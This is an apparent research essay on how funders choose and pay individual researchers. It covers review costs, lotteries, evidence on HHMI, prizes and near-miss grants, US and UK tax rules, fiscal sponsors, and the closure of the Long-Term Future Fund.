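*Face-to-face panel meetings versus remote evaluation of fellowship applications* (Bieri, Roser and colleagues, 2021) covers 134 applications to a Swiss scheme for junior researchers, which is closer to funding individuals. It compares the funder's decisions with those that would have resulted from ranking applicants by two reviewers' scores, without a panel meeting. The decision would have been the same for 87% of applicants, and for 73% of those in the middle group whom the panel discussed. Some of this agreement was inevitable, since the panel had started from the same two scores. Skipping the meetings would have cut evaluation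 costs by more than half, and applicants would have heard the result at least a month earlier.

### 166 days of work for each award

Applicants bear most of the cost of a slow process. *The costs and benefits of research grant funding peer review* (Pollitt, Taylor and colleagues, 2026) estimated that applying for and reviewing grants at two British funders cost 13% of the grants' value, and that applicants bore 89% of this cost.

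Herbert, Barnett and colleagues (2013), in *On the time spent preparing grant proposals*, surveyed 285 researchers who had applied to the Australian medical funder in March 2012. They found that a proposal took an average of 34 working days. The funder approved 731 of the 3,570 proposals it reviewed, or 20.5%, so applicants together spent about 166 working days (34 ÷ 0.205) for each award, which is most of a working year.

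Spending longer on a proposal didn't seem to help. Each extra ten days of the lead researcher's time went with a 9% lower chance of success, although the plausible range ran from 22% lower to 4% higher. Perhaps weaker proposals needed more work, or experienced researchers wrote faster. Applicants were also poor at guessing what reviewers would like. When a researcher had submitted two proposals and only one won, the winner was the researcher's own favourite in 82 of 174 cases. *To Apply or Not to Apply* (von Hippel and von Hippel, 2015) likewise found no link between time spent and success among American astronomers and psychologists, whose proposals took the lead researcher 116 hours and their colleagues 55.

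A 30-minute form greatly reduces the time applicants spend per award. At Fast Grants' success rate of about 4%, applicants spent a combined 12.5 hours for each award (0.5 ÷ 0.04). At the Australian success rate, it would be under two and a half hours.

Most quick schemes don't save that much. *Streamlined research funding using short proposals and accelerated peer review* (Barnett, Herbert and colleagues, 2015) describes a scheme in Queensland that limited proposals to 1,200 words and decided within eight weeks. Reviewers spent an average of 36 minutes on each proposal before meeting. Applicants still spent about seven days on each proposal, and only 21 of 228 eligible proposals were funded. That comes to about 78 days of applicants' work for each grant of up to A$80,000.

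The average time spent on a proposal rose from 34 to 38 days after the Australian medical funder cut sections from its application form. Researchers may decide how much effort a grant is worth and then put that much into whatever the form contains. If so, a shorter form saves time only when applicants believe that more polishing won't help.

Some of the time spent on proposals is useful. In Pollitt's survey, 80% of applicants said that preparing a proposal had improved their thinking to some extent, though only about one in ten of the people invited replied. A professor draws a salary while she writes, whereas an unaffiliated applicant who spent 34 days on a proposal would have to fund that time herself.

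### What hurried reviewers look at

Fast Grants' reviewers may have favoured people they had heard of, and other reviewers in a hurry may rely on a long list of papers or fluent writing. The NIH experiments partly support this worry. Forscher and colleagues found that reviewers agreed more about the investigator than about any other part of an application, and suggest that the reviewers may simply have been counting past papers and grants. Counting is reliable because every reviewer gets the same number, but it may not predict what a person will do next, and it gives reviewers no way to judge a newcomer.

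There is more direct evidence that quick reviewers favour acquaintances. In a trial where researchers voted on who should get funding, they took a median of five minutes to vote and gave people at their own institution 1.6 more votes per ballot than expected. The Thiel Fellowship similarly tends to recruit through its founder's networks. There is less evidence that polish misleads quick reviewers, and most of it comes from admissions like Scott Alexander's that he favours people who write well.

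Reviewers who take their time also use mental shortcuts. Carnes and Pier point out that reviewers can judge the same track record differently depending on whose it is, just as 41 degrees Fahrenheit feels warm in Wisconsin and cold in Florida. In 739 NIH critiques, reviewers called women applying to renew their grants "outstanding" or "excellent" more often than they did men, but gave the women worse scores than men with similar records.

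The remedy may depend more on what reviewers see than on how long they spend. The Queensland scheme didn't ask for evidence of a track record, Impetus Grants hid applicants' names while reviewers judged the idea, and both were quick. A funder that wants to choose people rather than ideas can't hide the person, but it can ask for something a stranger can supply, such as a piece of finished work, and read that before the CV.

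### Drawing lots

If reviewers can spot weak applications but can't rank good ones, a funder could stop ranking the good ones. Fang and colleagues suggest that NIH reviewers identify the top 20% of applications, then choose among them either at random or by the agency's priorities. New Zealand's Health Research Council already used a lottery for its Explorer Grants. Fang and Casadevall (2016) argue for a lottery at greater length in *Research Funding*, and some of the British applicants in Pollitt's survey asked for one.

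Suppose the fund with 400 applicants used its quick reading to find the best 80 and then drew 20 of them by lottery. By the selection formula, its grantees would average 0.3 × 1.40, or 0.42 standard deviations above the pool's average, compared with 0.62 if it took the 20 highest scores. That difference assumes that scores are as informative near the top as they are lower down. If the order of the best 80 is pure noise, the lottery would choose grantees who are just as good on average.

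The NIH results are closer to noise, though grants in the top two percentiles did earn significantly more citations than the rest. With heavy-tailed returns, those may be the grants that matter. This favours accepting the few clear winners, rejecting the clearly weak applicants and drawing lots for those near the funding line. The Swiss fellowship scheme did roughly this. Its panels discussed 67 of the 134 applicants, couldn't separate eight of them, and funded four by lot.

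A lottery would give an unknown applicant who passed the screen the same chance as a famous one. It would also suit funders who can't give applications a second reading, but it makes little sense for a judge like Tyler Cowen, whose donors are paying for his judgment of talent. He could still test that judgment by awarding a few grants at random among applicants he considered acceptable and later comparing them with his own picks.

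A short application form makes a lottery harder to run, because it attracts more applicants and someone still has to screen them all. Fast Grants drew more than 6,000 applications even with strict entry rules, and an open lottery with a 30-minute form would draw many more.

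## Whether the money made the difference

To separate the treatment effect from the selection effect, a funder needs to estimate what would have happened without the grant. Methods of judging a scheme differ mainly in where that estimate comes from. The table lists them from weakest to strongest.

| Kind of evidence | What it compares recipients with | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Famous alumni | Nobody | Ignores selection and leaves out the failures |
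| Recipients' surveys | Recipients' guesses about life without the grant | Gratitude and guesswork |
| Before-and-after counts | Their own earlier work | Regression to the mean, and careers change with age |
| Matched comparisons | Similar people who didn't get the grant | Judges may have seen something that the data lack |
| Near-miss comparisons | Applicants just below the cut-off | Covers only borderline applicants |
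| Random allocation | Applicants who lost a draw | Needs many applicants and a willing funder |

The billions that the Thiel Fellowship's admirers add up belong in the first row, the surveys of Fast Grants recipients and MacArthur fellows in the second, and the study of MacArthur fellows' citations in the third. Nobody seems to have published a matched comparison, a near-miss comparison or a randomized trial of any of the five precedents. The better evidence comes from other schemes, nearly all for scientists with university jobs.

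The order is only a rough guide, because a funder would learn more from a careful matched comparison of 2,000 people than from a near-miss comparison of 20.

### The Howard Hughes investigators

Azoulay, Graff Zivin and Manso's *Incentives and Creativity* (2011) is still the strongest study of funding people. It compares 73 scientists whom HHMI appointed between 1993 and 1995 with a control group of 393 scientists who had won prizes early in their careers and relied on NIH grants, which were hard to renew after a failure. Both groups had funding, so the study doesn't compare funding with no funding.

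The HHMI scientists already had stronger records before their appointments, with on average 2.3 times as many papers in the most-cited 1% as the controls. To adjust for this, the researchers first estimated the probability, *p*, that HHMI would appoint a scientist with a given record. They based the estimate on gender, degree, career age, type of laboratory, NIH funding, and high-impact papers with the scientist as last author, who in biology is usually the head of the laboratory. They then gave more weight to the controls who most resembled HHMI appointees. In the usual version of this method, each control counts as *p* / (1 − *p*) of a person, so someone with a 50% chance of appointment counts as one person, and someone with a 5% chance as about a twentieth of one.

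Second, they compared changes instead of levels. If the HHMI scientists had gone from two top papers to five over some period, and the weighted controls from two to three, the estimated effect would be two papers.

By this method, HHMI appointment raised scientists' total output by 39% and their output of papers in the top 1% by 96%. They also published 35% more papers that did worse than anything they had written before, which the researchers took as a sign of bolder research. But if the estimates are comparable, these weak papers hardly changed as a share of total output, while the share of top papers rose by about 40%, which looks more like better work than riskier work.

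### Why 96% may be too high

José Luis Ricón, who writes the blog Nintil, doubts the effect largely because of how HHMI chose people. HHMI interviewed its candidates, but the researchers could weight the controls only by what was in their data, which explained just 16% of the variation in whom HHMI chose. If the judges noticed promise that didn't yet show in a publication list, the researchers would have credited the grant with successes that came from good selection.

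Ricón compares the problem to picking fund managers by their past returns, when some are skilled and others have only been lucky. Suppose HHMI's scientists have a true average of four top papers every five years, and the pool of controls averages two. Matching on past record selects controls who also produced four. If half of the variation among controls is luck, the selected controls will average only three in the next five years. The HHMI scientists will look 33% more productive, even if the award did nothing. In the real data, the controls' output of top papers fell after the appointments, and the researchers didn't explain why.

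The size of the effect also depends on the method. The 96% comes from the weighted estimate, which the researchers say is more prone to bias if the two groups were already on different paths. Their simpler comparison of changes gives 43%, which is still large and safer to quote, though selection could explain part of it too.

Azoulay himself has cautioned that it's unclear how well the HHMI model would scale. When Ricón wrote, HHMI had about 250 investigators, each receiving roughly $1 million a year. It renewed more than 80% of them, so the median investigator had 16 years of support. A one-year grant differs from this model even if it gives the recipient the same freedom.

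The investigators were also established scientists inside universities. In the years the study covers, universities nominated the candidates, so an unaffiliated person couldn't have entered. The judges looked for a major paper written without the candidate's former supervisor, and they treated a federal grant as evidence that someone could manage a laboratory. The study is decent evidence that people who already run good laboratories do better work with longer, freer funding, but it doesn't tell us about the effect of giving six months' living costs to someone with no laboratory or salary.

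The NIH has its own award for people rather than projects, the Director's Pioneer Award, and its evaluators had a better control group because they could include finalists who lost. Ninety-four experts rated 1,923 papers by the 35 winners from 2004 to 2006 and by scientists in several comparison groups. They rated the winners' work above the finalists', and the winners also had more very highly cited papers. However, the finalists had slightly weaker records before the award, so the comparison was imperfect. For the same money, ordinary NIH grants chosen at random would have produced about twice as many papers and, in most cases, more total citations. A funder would prefer the Pioneer Award only if it valued a few outstanding papers more than many good ones.

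### What prestige does by itself

A famous grant gives people prestige as well as money, and studies of prizes help to separate their effects. The Fields Medal, the top award in mathematics, came with only about $15,000, so any effect on its winners must come mostly from the honour and the opportunities it brings.

Borjas and Doran (2013), in *Prizes and Productivity*, compared Fields medallists with mathematicians who might easily have won. They drew these contenders from the winners of six other major prizes that predict a Fields Medal well. The medal's rules make this comparison unusually good because they can exclude strong candidates for reasons unrelated to their work. Committees award the medal only every four years, to at most four people, none over 40. Oded Schramm, who did celebrated work on probability, missed his best chance because he was born three weeks too early.

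Borjas and Doran found that medallists and contenders published at similar rates until the year of the medal. Afterwards the medallists' output fell well below the contenders', whether measured by papers, citations or students. About half of the decline came from medallists trying unfamiliar subjects, often outside pure mathematics, where each paper takes longer to write.

The result probably overstates the harm. Two of the six prizes, the Abel and the Wolf, usually go to mathematicians late in their careers, so the contenders may include too many people who stayed productive into old age. Whether the change was bad also depends on what the funder wants. John Charles Fields hoped that his medal would encourage further achievement, so by his standard fewer theorems would be a disappointment. The MacArthur Foundation hopes that its fellows will take risks, and might be pleased if a geometer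 spent five years learning biology and published very little.

Other prizes have had different effects. Economists who won the John Bates Clark Medal, which is for people under 40, went on to publish more than a comparable group who didn't win. Borjas and Doran also caution that mathematicians need little equipment, whereas a prize in the physical sciences may bring in money for research, according to NBER's digest of their work, *Prizes and Productivity* (2014).

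Bhattacharya, Bollyky and colleagues (2023), in *Resting on Their Laureates?*, compared 140 Nobel laureates in medicine with winners of the Lasker Award, a slightly less famous medical prize. In the decade before the Nobel, laureates published about one more paper a year than Lasker winners at the same career stage. Ten years after it, they published about one fewer. The researchers think speeches, committees and travel are the most likely cause of the change, but they accept that laureates may have had a burst of ideas that nobody could have kept up. This is weaker evidence than the Fields Medal study because the laureates and the comparison group were already on different paths before the prize.

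Prestige could distort the HHMI results in the other direction. If scientists cite a paper because its author is famous, a grant can raise citations without improving the work. *Matthew* (Azoulay, Stuart and Wang, 2012) tested this using only papers that HHMI investigators had published before their appointment, which the money couldn't have improved. It paired each paper with one by a similar scientist without the award, from the same journal and year and with almost the same number of citations at the time of the appointment.

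Citations didn't rise for papers published two or more years before the appointment. Papers from the year just before it received about 24 more citations over the next decade than their matched papers, which received 68. That would move a paper from the 72nd percentile to the 81st. So fame alone is unlikely to explain most of a 96% rise in top papers, though it may explain some of it, since the effect was strongest for recent work.

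The benefit was also larger for younger and less eminent scientists, for papers in less prestigious journals and for unusual topics. In all these cases, readers have less information for judging quality. If the same holds outside universities, a well-known grant may do more for an obscure recipient's reputation than for a professor's, and some of the apparent improvement in the recipient's work will be due to publicity.

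### People who only just missed

Reviewers are bad at ranking good applicants, which makes it easier to measure whether a grant helped. If a fund pays for the top 50 of 300 applicants, the people ranked 46th to 50th are probably no better than those ranked 51st to 55th, but only the first group gets money. Any later difference between the groups, averaged over many rounds, is mostly the effect of the grant. *The effects of an early career international mobility grant on scientific performance* applies this method to a Dutch grant that sends young researchers abroad for up to two years. The method requires a committee's ranking of everyone who applied, so it doesn't work when a single judge only sorts applications into yes and no.

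In the Netherlands, researchers who narrowly won an early-career grant collected more than twice as much research funding over the next eight years as those who narrowly lost, partly because the losers applied less often. *Funding Landscape of Early-Career Scientists* (2026) recounts that at the NIH, a single early near miss was associated with a more than 10% chance of leaving the agency's funding system for good. But the near-miss applicants who stayed later did better than the narrow winners, which suggested that failure had toughened them.

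A much larger 2025 study, covering 109,624 applications to six funders in Europe and North America, supports the first result and casts doubt on the second. Among all early-career applicants, 26% of winners later won a further grant, compared with 15% of those rejected. Near the funding line, the gap was only about three points (20% and 18% after rounding). So the grant caused about three of the original 11 points, and differences between the applicants account for the other eight. The researchers estimated a roughly 9% chance that the grant had no real benefit.

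The early grant seems to have worked by keeping people applying for funding. A typical winner had a 36% chance of applying again within five years, compared with 29% for a typical loser. Reviewers didn't score previous winners any higher the next time, and the narrow winners' later papers didn't attract more citations than the narrow losers'.

The 2025 study by the Research on Research Institute (RoRI), *Largest study of its kind shows that the ‘Matthew effect’ in science*, attributes the toughened losers' success to selection. Suppose 100 winners and 100 narrow losers are equally good. If all the winners reapply but only the 50 losers whose work has gone best do so, the losers who reapply will look better than the winners, although losing did not improve their work. A scheme that follows only the rejected applicants who reapply will overestimate how well rejected applicants do in the same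 way.

Near-miss studies measure a grant's effect on borderline applicants, which may differ from its effect on the best ones. This is a serious limitation when returns are heavy-tailed. IZA's *Does winning an ERC grant improve scientific productivity in the long run?* (2023) reports that European Research Council grants had little effect overall, with gains only for top-ranked winners in certain fields. A study of only the applicants near the cut-off would have missed those gains. The effect could also be smaller for outstanding applicants, if they have so many other offers that the grant changes less for them.

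Random allocation among borderline applicants would remove any doubt about whether the people just above and just below the funding line were alike. RoRI's *The experimental research funders handbook* explains how to design such trials, and some of RoRI's partners are running them. Like a near-miss study, though, a lottery among borderline applicants shows only what a grant does for those applicants. To learn what it does for the strongest applicants, a funder would have to refuse some of them at random, which few donors would want to do.

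### How early-stage funders judge themselves

Newer funders mostly don't use these comparisons. Asparouhova interviewed funders, administrators and grantees in the summer of 2022, with support from Schmidt Futures, which also funded two of the organisations she profiled. She found that funders prefer qualitative judgements to numbers and look at the whole portfolio instead of the success rate. One administrator told her that a good outcome could be one extremely successful project among failures, or even nothing but failures if the grantees later did important work elsewhere. Many interviewees said, without being asked, that they had a high tolerance for failure. Some regarded a failed project as a useful finding about what doesn't work.

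Judging the whole portfolio makes sense when returns are heavy-tailed, but these standards are very hard to fail. If the funder counts successful projects as successes, failed ones as knowledge gained, and anything a grantee does later in life as a further benefit, no result could persuade it to stop.

The funders care about what would have happened without their money. Asparouhova asked administrators and grantees where grantees would have applied if the programme hadn't existed. In most cases, especially for rapid grants, they said the grantees wouldn't have applied anywhere. But those grantees might still have done the work in the evenings or persuaded an employer to pay for it.

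The Pioneer Award's evaluators asked applicants the NIH had turned down whether they had pursued their ideas anyway. Of these, 80% had done so at least partly, and 24% had pursued the whole idea, by using other grants or working unfunded. This suggests the money mattered much less than winners tend to say. It could still have mattered a good deal, because 20% had dropped the idea and 56% had pursued only part of it. These applicants also had unusually good alternatives. Reviewers had marked down some proposals because another funder was likely to pay, and one candidate already had an NIH grant pending for the same area.

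### Why small schemes can't measure their hits

Suppose that 5% of a fund's acceptable applicants would do something outstanding without a grant, and that a grant doubles this to 10%. The fund gives out its money by lottery and compares winners with losers. It wants 80% power, meaning an 80% chance of detecting a difference of that size, at the usual 5% level of statistical significance. The number of people it needs in each group is:

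*n* = [1.96 × √(2 × 0.075 × 0.925) + 0.842 × √(0.05 × 0.95 + 0.10 × 0.90)]² ÷ (0.10 − 0.05)² ≈ 435

The 1.96 comes from the significance level, the 0.842 comes from the power, and the 0.075 is the average of the two success rates. The fund therefore needs about 870 people, half of whom receive no money.

Funding 435 people would take Emergent Ventures' main track nearly two and a half years, at about 180 grants a year. It would take ACX Grants ten rounds the size of its 2025 one, and the Thiel Fellowship 36 years at 12 fellows a year. Each program would then have to wait to see how the recipients' careers turned out.

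With 50 people in each group, the fund would have only about a one in seven chance of detecting the doubling. The most likely result would be a handful of successes in each group and no firm conclusion, even though the grants were working extremely well. The rarer the outcomes that matter, the less a funder can learn from counting successes in a small scheme. If a grant raises the success rate from 1% to 2%, each group needs about 2,300 people to detect the difference.

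Detecting an effect on a more common outcome takes far fewer people. If a grant raises the share of applicants still working on their chosen problem two years later from 40% to 60%, then by the same formula a study would need 97 people in each group to detect the change. People who stay with a problem may not solve it, and some ought to leave. But a fund that exists to let people work full time should want to know whether its grants do that, and several small funds could reach that number together by asking their applicants the same questions and pooling the answers.

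Even a fund that can't run a lottery could follow up the people it rejects. Before deciding, it could ask every applicant what they will do without the grant, and record how the judge ranked them. A year or two later, it could ask everyone what they actually did. The people who gave up are probably the least likely to reply, so the fund should also check for public traces such as papers, code or a new job. Applicants may exaggerate their need if they think it affects their chances, which is a reason to keep their answers from the judge until after the decision.

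The most useful replies would come from applicants who narrowly missed getting a grant. If eight of the ten people just below the line did the work anyway, the fund should suspect that most of those just above it would have done so without a grant too. Ten cases are far too few to measure a treatment effect, but the fund might still decide on that evidence to give its next grants to people with fewer alternatives.

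## Paying individuals: tax law and host organisations

A funder that wants to back people with few alternatives may not be legally able to pay them. In the United States, this depends on what kind of body holds the money. A rich donor can give her own money to anyone, but she gets no tax deduction and must report gifts to any one person that total more than $19,000 in 2026 (Internal Revenue Service [IRS], 2025). If she puts the money into a tax-exempt body, she gets the deduction but loses much of that freedom. A private foundation, which usually gets its money from one family or company, needs advance approval to pay people to do research. A donor-advised fund can't pay them at all. A public charity, which usually has many donors, can pay them if it keeps good records.

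### Private foundations and advance approval

Congress added section 4945 to the tax code in 1969. Under this rule, a private foundation owes a penalty tax on a grant to an individual for "travel, study, or other similar purposes" unless the IRS has already approved its procedure for choosing and supervising grantees. The tax starts at 20%, so a foundation that paid a researcher $60,000 without that approval would owe $12,000. The rule does not cover grants to relieve hardship, such as money for a poor family's furniture.

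According to the IRS's *IRC Section 4945(g) Individual Grants*, a foundation must show that it will choose grantees objectively from a reasonably large group, that the people choosing don't stand to gain from the result, and that it plans to collect reports. The grant can be to achieve a specific objective, produce a report or improve someone's scientific skill, which should cover most AI safety research.

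Under these rules, a foundation can still choose someone for their personal qualities. The IRS accepts an interviewer's opinion of a candidate's motivation, character and potential as a reason for awarding a scholarship. Its guidance doesn't require a particular procedure and doesn't seem to rule out having one person judge the candidates. But in a 1985 ruling, the IRS refused to treat a trust's scholarships as objective because the trust gave preference to its founder's family.

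IRS examiners may also read a sample of the files on rejected applicants, to check that the foundation treated them fairly. A careful foundation should therefore already have many of the records needed to compare its winners with its runners-up.

The application for approval costs $3,500 in 2026, according to the accounting firm RSM. One approval covers all later grants under the same procedure, but any grant made before approval is taxable, even if the programme meets every other requirement, according to IRS training material. Under the IRS's *Instructions for Form 8940* (2025), a foundation that has heard nothing by the 45th day after applying can treat its procedure as approved.

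The IRS can still object after the 45 days have passed. In a 1981 ruling, it let a foundation finish paying the fixed sums it had already awarded, but treated any renewals as taxable. A new foundation that relies on the 45-day rule therefore takes less risk by awarding three years of funding at the start than by making one-year grants and hoping to renew them.

A foundation doesn't need approval for a prize that has no conditions and isn't intended to finance future work. This exception suits medals better than research grants. The foundation can also hire a researcher as a consultant, because the IRS doesn't normally count pay for services as a grant, but the researcher then has to do work for the foundation.

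### Donor-advised funds and public charities

A donor-advised fund is an account at a charity. The donor gets a tax deduction when she pays in, and later recommends where the money should go. Under section 4966 of the U.S. Code (2014), any payment from such a fund "to any natural person" is taxable, and no approval procedure exempts it. The penalty is 20% for the charity that runs the fund and 5% for managers who knowingly agreed to the payment, according to the law firm Simpson Thacher (2023). On a $60,000 payment, that would be $12,000 and $3,000.

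Certain scholarship and disaster relief funds don't count as donor-advised funds. The Treasury proposed more detailed definitions in November 2023, and the Council on Foundations' *Proposed Rule* still described them as proposed in May 2026.

Public charities have much more freedom to pay individuals. The IRS's *Rev. Rul. 56-304* (1956) lets charities give money to individuals "on a true charitable basis" if they keep a record of each payment. The record must include the recipient's name and address, the amount, the purpose, how the charity chose the recipient, and any relationship between the recipient and the charity's insiders or major donors.

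A charity that ignores this can lose its tax exemption. The IRS's *Determination Letter 202340019* (2023) revoked one organisation's exemption partly because the organisation had no grant applications, award letters or follow-up reports. It had also made improper payments to insiders.

Foundations and donor-advised funds can reach individuals indirectly by giving to a public charity that makes its own grants. If a foundation does this, the charity must choose the recipients itself. The foundation can't earmark the money for a named person or privately agree with the charity on who will get it. Emergent Ventures fits this pattern, since Thiel's foundation gave to the Mercatus Center and Cowen picked the recipients.

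### Fellowships, prizes and pay for services

According to the IRS's *Topic no. 421, Scholarships, fellowship grants, and other grants*, fellowships and grants are tax-free only for people studying for a degree, and only when spent on things like tuition fees and required books. An unaffiliated researcher who isn't studying for a degree therefore owes income tax on a fellowship, including the part she spends on rent.

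She may not owe self-employment tax, though. This tax pays for Social Security pensions and Medicare, and the IRS's *Self-employment tax (Social Security and Medicare taxes)* gives the rate as 15.3%. The leading case is the U.S. Tax Court's *Spiegelman, Marc W. v. Comm* (1994). Marc Spiegelman, a geologist, had a one-year $27,500 fellowship from Columbia University to study how magma rises through the earth. He chose the subject himself, had no duties and kept the rights to his work. Columbia reported the payments as "nonemployee compensation", and the IRS demanded $1,790 in self-employment tax on the half he received in 1989. The court ruled that he did not owe the tax because the money came from the donor's generosity, not from a business he was running.

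The result changes if the funder gets something in return. The court contrasted Spiegelman's fellowship with the arrangement in a 1957 IRS ruling, where a researcher worked without supervision but his funder kept the patent rights. The IRS treated him as an independent contractor, so he owed self-employment tax. Iowa State University's Center for Agricultural Law and Taxation describes a later case in which a doctoral student did research for his father's company, and the court also treated the company's payments as business income.

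Spiegelman's case is reassuring for unaffiliated researchers, but it doesn't settle how every grant is taxed. He was a postdoctoral fellow, and the court found that he did the research mainly to further his own education and training. An experienced programmer who has promised a funder a specific piece of software would have a weaker case for not owing self-employment tax. IRS training material treats paying someone to write a book as a grant if the writer isn't providing services to the foundation, but it covers the rules for foundations, not self-employment tax.

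Prizes are also taxable. Under the U.S. Code (2011), a winner can avoid the tax only if she did nothing to enter, owes no substantial future work, and has the prize paid to a charity or government body. MacArthur fellows seem to meet the first two conditions, but they would have to give up the money to meet the third. Prizes are not subject to self-employment tax, however, and the IRS once applied this rule even to someone who entered contests regularly.

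A foreign recipient can lose more to tax if an award may be spent on anything. The University of Richmond's *Prizes and Awards* explains that such an award counts as a prize, and that the university must withhold 30% of it if the winner is a nonresident for tax purposes. The rate for a scholarship can be 14%. On $60,000, the difference is $9,600, although a tax treaty may reduce the tax.

### Charities in the United Kingdom

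British law has no equivalent of section 4945 and doesn't divide charities into private foundations and public charities. In England and Wales, a charity's trustees can fund an individual if the grant advances the charity's stated purposes and benefits the public, and any private benefit is incidental. For research, this normally means choosing a useful subject and making the results public. Trustees don't need advance approval for their grant procedure, but they must manage conflicts of interest and be able to show how the money was spent. The charity can lose tax relief on spending that wasn't charitable.

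In the UK, a scholarship is free of income tax if the holder is in full-time education, but an unaffiliated researcher usually isn't. She will probably owe tax if she does research as a profession or if the charity is in effect employing her, whereas a gift with nothing expected in return may be tax-free. She should settle how her grant will be taxed before she agrees a budget.

### One $60,000 grant by three routes

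Suppose a former physics teacher in Texas, with no employer, wins $60,000 to spend 2026 studying how to detect deception in AI models. She is single, has no other income or deductible costs, and receives all the money that year. Texas has no state income tax, so she owes only federal tax. In the first two routes, the funder receives only progress reports in return, so the payment is a fellowship like Spiegelman's. In the third route, a host organisation employs her. It charges 10%, pays the employer's payroll tax out of the grant and provides no other benefits.

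| | Private foundation | Public charity | Host organisation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Main checks | Approved procedure, no insiders or their close family, yearly and final reports | Charitable purpose, method of selection, links to insiders | Fit with the host's mission, source of funding |
| Extra delay | Up to 45 days before the foundation's first grant, then none | None set by law | Perhaps two weeks for a decision, plus hiring |
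| Host's fee | $0 | $0 | $6,000 |
| Employer's payroll tax | $0 | $0 | $3,837 |
| Her payroll tax | $0 | $0 | $3,837 |
| Her income tax | $5,020 | $5,020 | $3,840 |
| Left to live on | $54,980 | $54,980 | $42,486 |

For the fellowship, she subtracts the standard deduction of $16,100 from $60,000, which leaves $43,900. She pays 10% income tax on the first $12,400 and 12% on the rest. For the job, the host keeps $6,000 and uses the remaining $54,000 to pay her a salary of $50,163 and its 7.65% payroll tax on that salary. She also pays 7.65% payroll tax, plus income tax.

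The host route costs her about $12,500, but part of that is payroll tax, which counts towards her Social Security pension. She would earn no such credit from a fellowship that isn't subject to self-employment tax.

If the public charity had instead hired her as a contractor to write a report for its own use, she would owe about $8,478 in self-employment tax and $4,511 in income tax, leaving $47,011. (A deduction for business income could save her up to about $950.) The wording of a grant agreement can change what a researcher keeps by about $8,000, even if she does much the same work. But the wording only has this effect if it matches what actually happens.

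The funder's duties continue after payment. If the teacher's report doesn't arrive, a private foundation must investigate, withhold further payments and take reasonable steps to recover money she has spent on something else. A public charity has more freedom in how closely it follows up, but must still show that the grant served its purpose.

### What a host adds

Tax-exempt charities that take in outside projects are often called fiscal sponsors. The sponsor usually receives the grant, employs the researcher and takes legal responsibility for the project. Because the researcher then has an employer, the money is no longer strictly an individual grant.

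According to its *FAQs*, Ashgro is a host organisation that specialises in AI safety. It considers independent technical researchers who have won a grant to be strong candidates, and it handles their accounts, legal work and tax filings. It can work with projects in most countries. It typically charges between 5% and 10% of a project's revenue, and the teacher would keep about $2,200 more at 5% than at 10%.

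Other hosts only take projects larger than hers. Convergence Analysis charges a fee of about 7% and decides within two weeks of an introductory call, but it requires a project to spend at least $100,000 a year and says it often turns projects down because it lacks capacity (*Fiscal sponsorships for AI safety research*). Needing a host also means a second organisation can reject the project, whereas Cowen wanted "only a single layer of no".

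A host that employs a researcher can also usually get group insurance more easily than the researcher could alone, and some hosts can sponsor visas. Impala's *Rethink Priorities*, a profile of a research organisation that also hosts projects, reports 71 staff taken on for those projects since July 2022 and 20 British and American visa applications. A researcher who needs a visa may care more about getting one than about the fee.

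A host's name on an application reassures the next funder, as a university's would. A host also gives the grantee access to money from donor-advised funds and from foundations that pay only public charities. A landlord may find a payslip more convincing than an email announcing a grant.

In return, the researcher gives up some independence. Legally, her project belongs to the host, which must make sure she spends the money on charitable work. Ashgro can't support election candidates and has to limit its lobbying, and a paper backing a particular AI safety bill could count as lobbying. The essay *EA orgs' legal structure inhibits risk taking and information sharing*, about organisations in the effective altruism movement, warns that projects under one host share legal risks and bad publicity. This gives hosts a reason to avoid controversial people, whom individual grants are supposed to help.

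### Working without a host

A researcher with no host has to do her own administration as well as her research. She needs to keep receipts, find health insurance, save for retirement and pay for her own equipment and software. If she studies human volunteers, she may have to find an ethics board willing to review the work. She also has to arrange any visa herself, and many work visas require an employer.

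Funders typically don't withhold tax from fellowships paid to Americans, so a grantee may have to send the IRS estimated payments during the year. The teacher's $5,020 would be split into four payments of $1,255. A grantee who treats the full $60,000 as spending money could run out of money before she has paid her tax.

She should also ask when the foundation will pay. If it paid her $30,000 in each of two calendar years, and she had no other income, she could use the standard deduction twice. At 2026 rates, her total income tax would fall from $5,020 to $2,840, at almost no cost to the foundation.

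## How AI safety grants to individuals compare

Until August 2026, the Texas physics teacher would probably have applied first to the Long-Term Future Fund (LTFF). It took applications year-round for work on large-scale risks, in recent years mostly risks from AI, and it funded people who had no employer. The fund belonged to the Centre for Effective Altruism (CEA), a charity in the effective altruism movement, which tries to work out how to do the most good with limited money. CEA's grantmaking arm, EA Funds, counts more than 820 LTFF grants since 2017, worth just under $35 million in total, or about $42,000 on average.

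### Part-time managers and 878 applications

In 2020 the LTFF ran three rounds, received 211 applications and funded 34 (16%). A new chair then opened it to applications at any time. In the year to March 2023 it received 878 applications and funded 263 (30%), for about $9.1 million. Emergent Ventures, by comparison, funded roughly 10% of its early applicants.

Raising the share of applicants funded from 16% to 30% lowers selection intensity from about 1.52 to 1.16. If the managers' judgement had a validity of 0.3, the average grantee would have been 0.35 standard deviations above the pool's average instead of 0.46. That is a small loss if the pool stayed as good, since the fund was making nearly eight times as many grants.

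The managers had other jobs, often in AI safety research, and generally gave the fund 3 to 10 hours a week. If six of them averaged six hours a week for 48 weeks, they spent 1,728 hours in total, or about two hours per application, including emails. By default, one manager investigated each application and the chair took a second look. So the process was closer to Cowen's single judge than to a panel, except that an applicant's chances depended on which manager investigated the application.

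In the 16 months before the chair stepped down in 2023, the median wait was 29 days. The average over the fund's whole history was 54 days, because a few people had waited a very long time. The outgoing chair took a fair share of the blame for the delays and gave several causes. Part-time managers with no boss found it hard to keep deadlines, and rolling applications gave every applicant a separate deadline. The cryptocurrency exchange FTX collapsed in November 2022, and with it the Future Fund, a large donor to AI safety. More people then applied to the LTFF, and each decision mattered more. The chair had also become a bottleneck, assigning files and checking other people's work.

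Cowen fits his grants around another job too, and he makes about 180 a year through his main track. He doesn't have to wait for colleagues, which may matter more than how many hours he spends on grants.

The LTFF also stopped publishing detailed reports on its grants and let grantees stay off its public list. The chair defended both changes, saying they helped the fund make more good grants, and saw no particular reason to think the quality of its choices had fallen. But without the reports, outsiders had little way to check that.

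### Why the fund closed

EA Funds' *Closing the LTFF, Spending Down Funds, and a New AI Fund* gives Caleb Parikh's reasons for closing the LTFF, which he led at the end. Few other funders made AI safety grants in 2017, but several now run large programmes for research, policy and career changes. He and the other managers also had work they thought more useful. He doubts that full-time grantmakers develop deep views of a field, since they spend little time doing research or building organisations. The LTFF had therefore relied on people who did safety work for most of the week, and accepted that they would be short of time.

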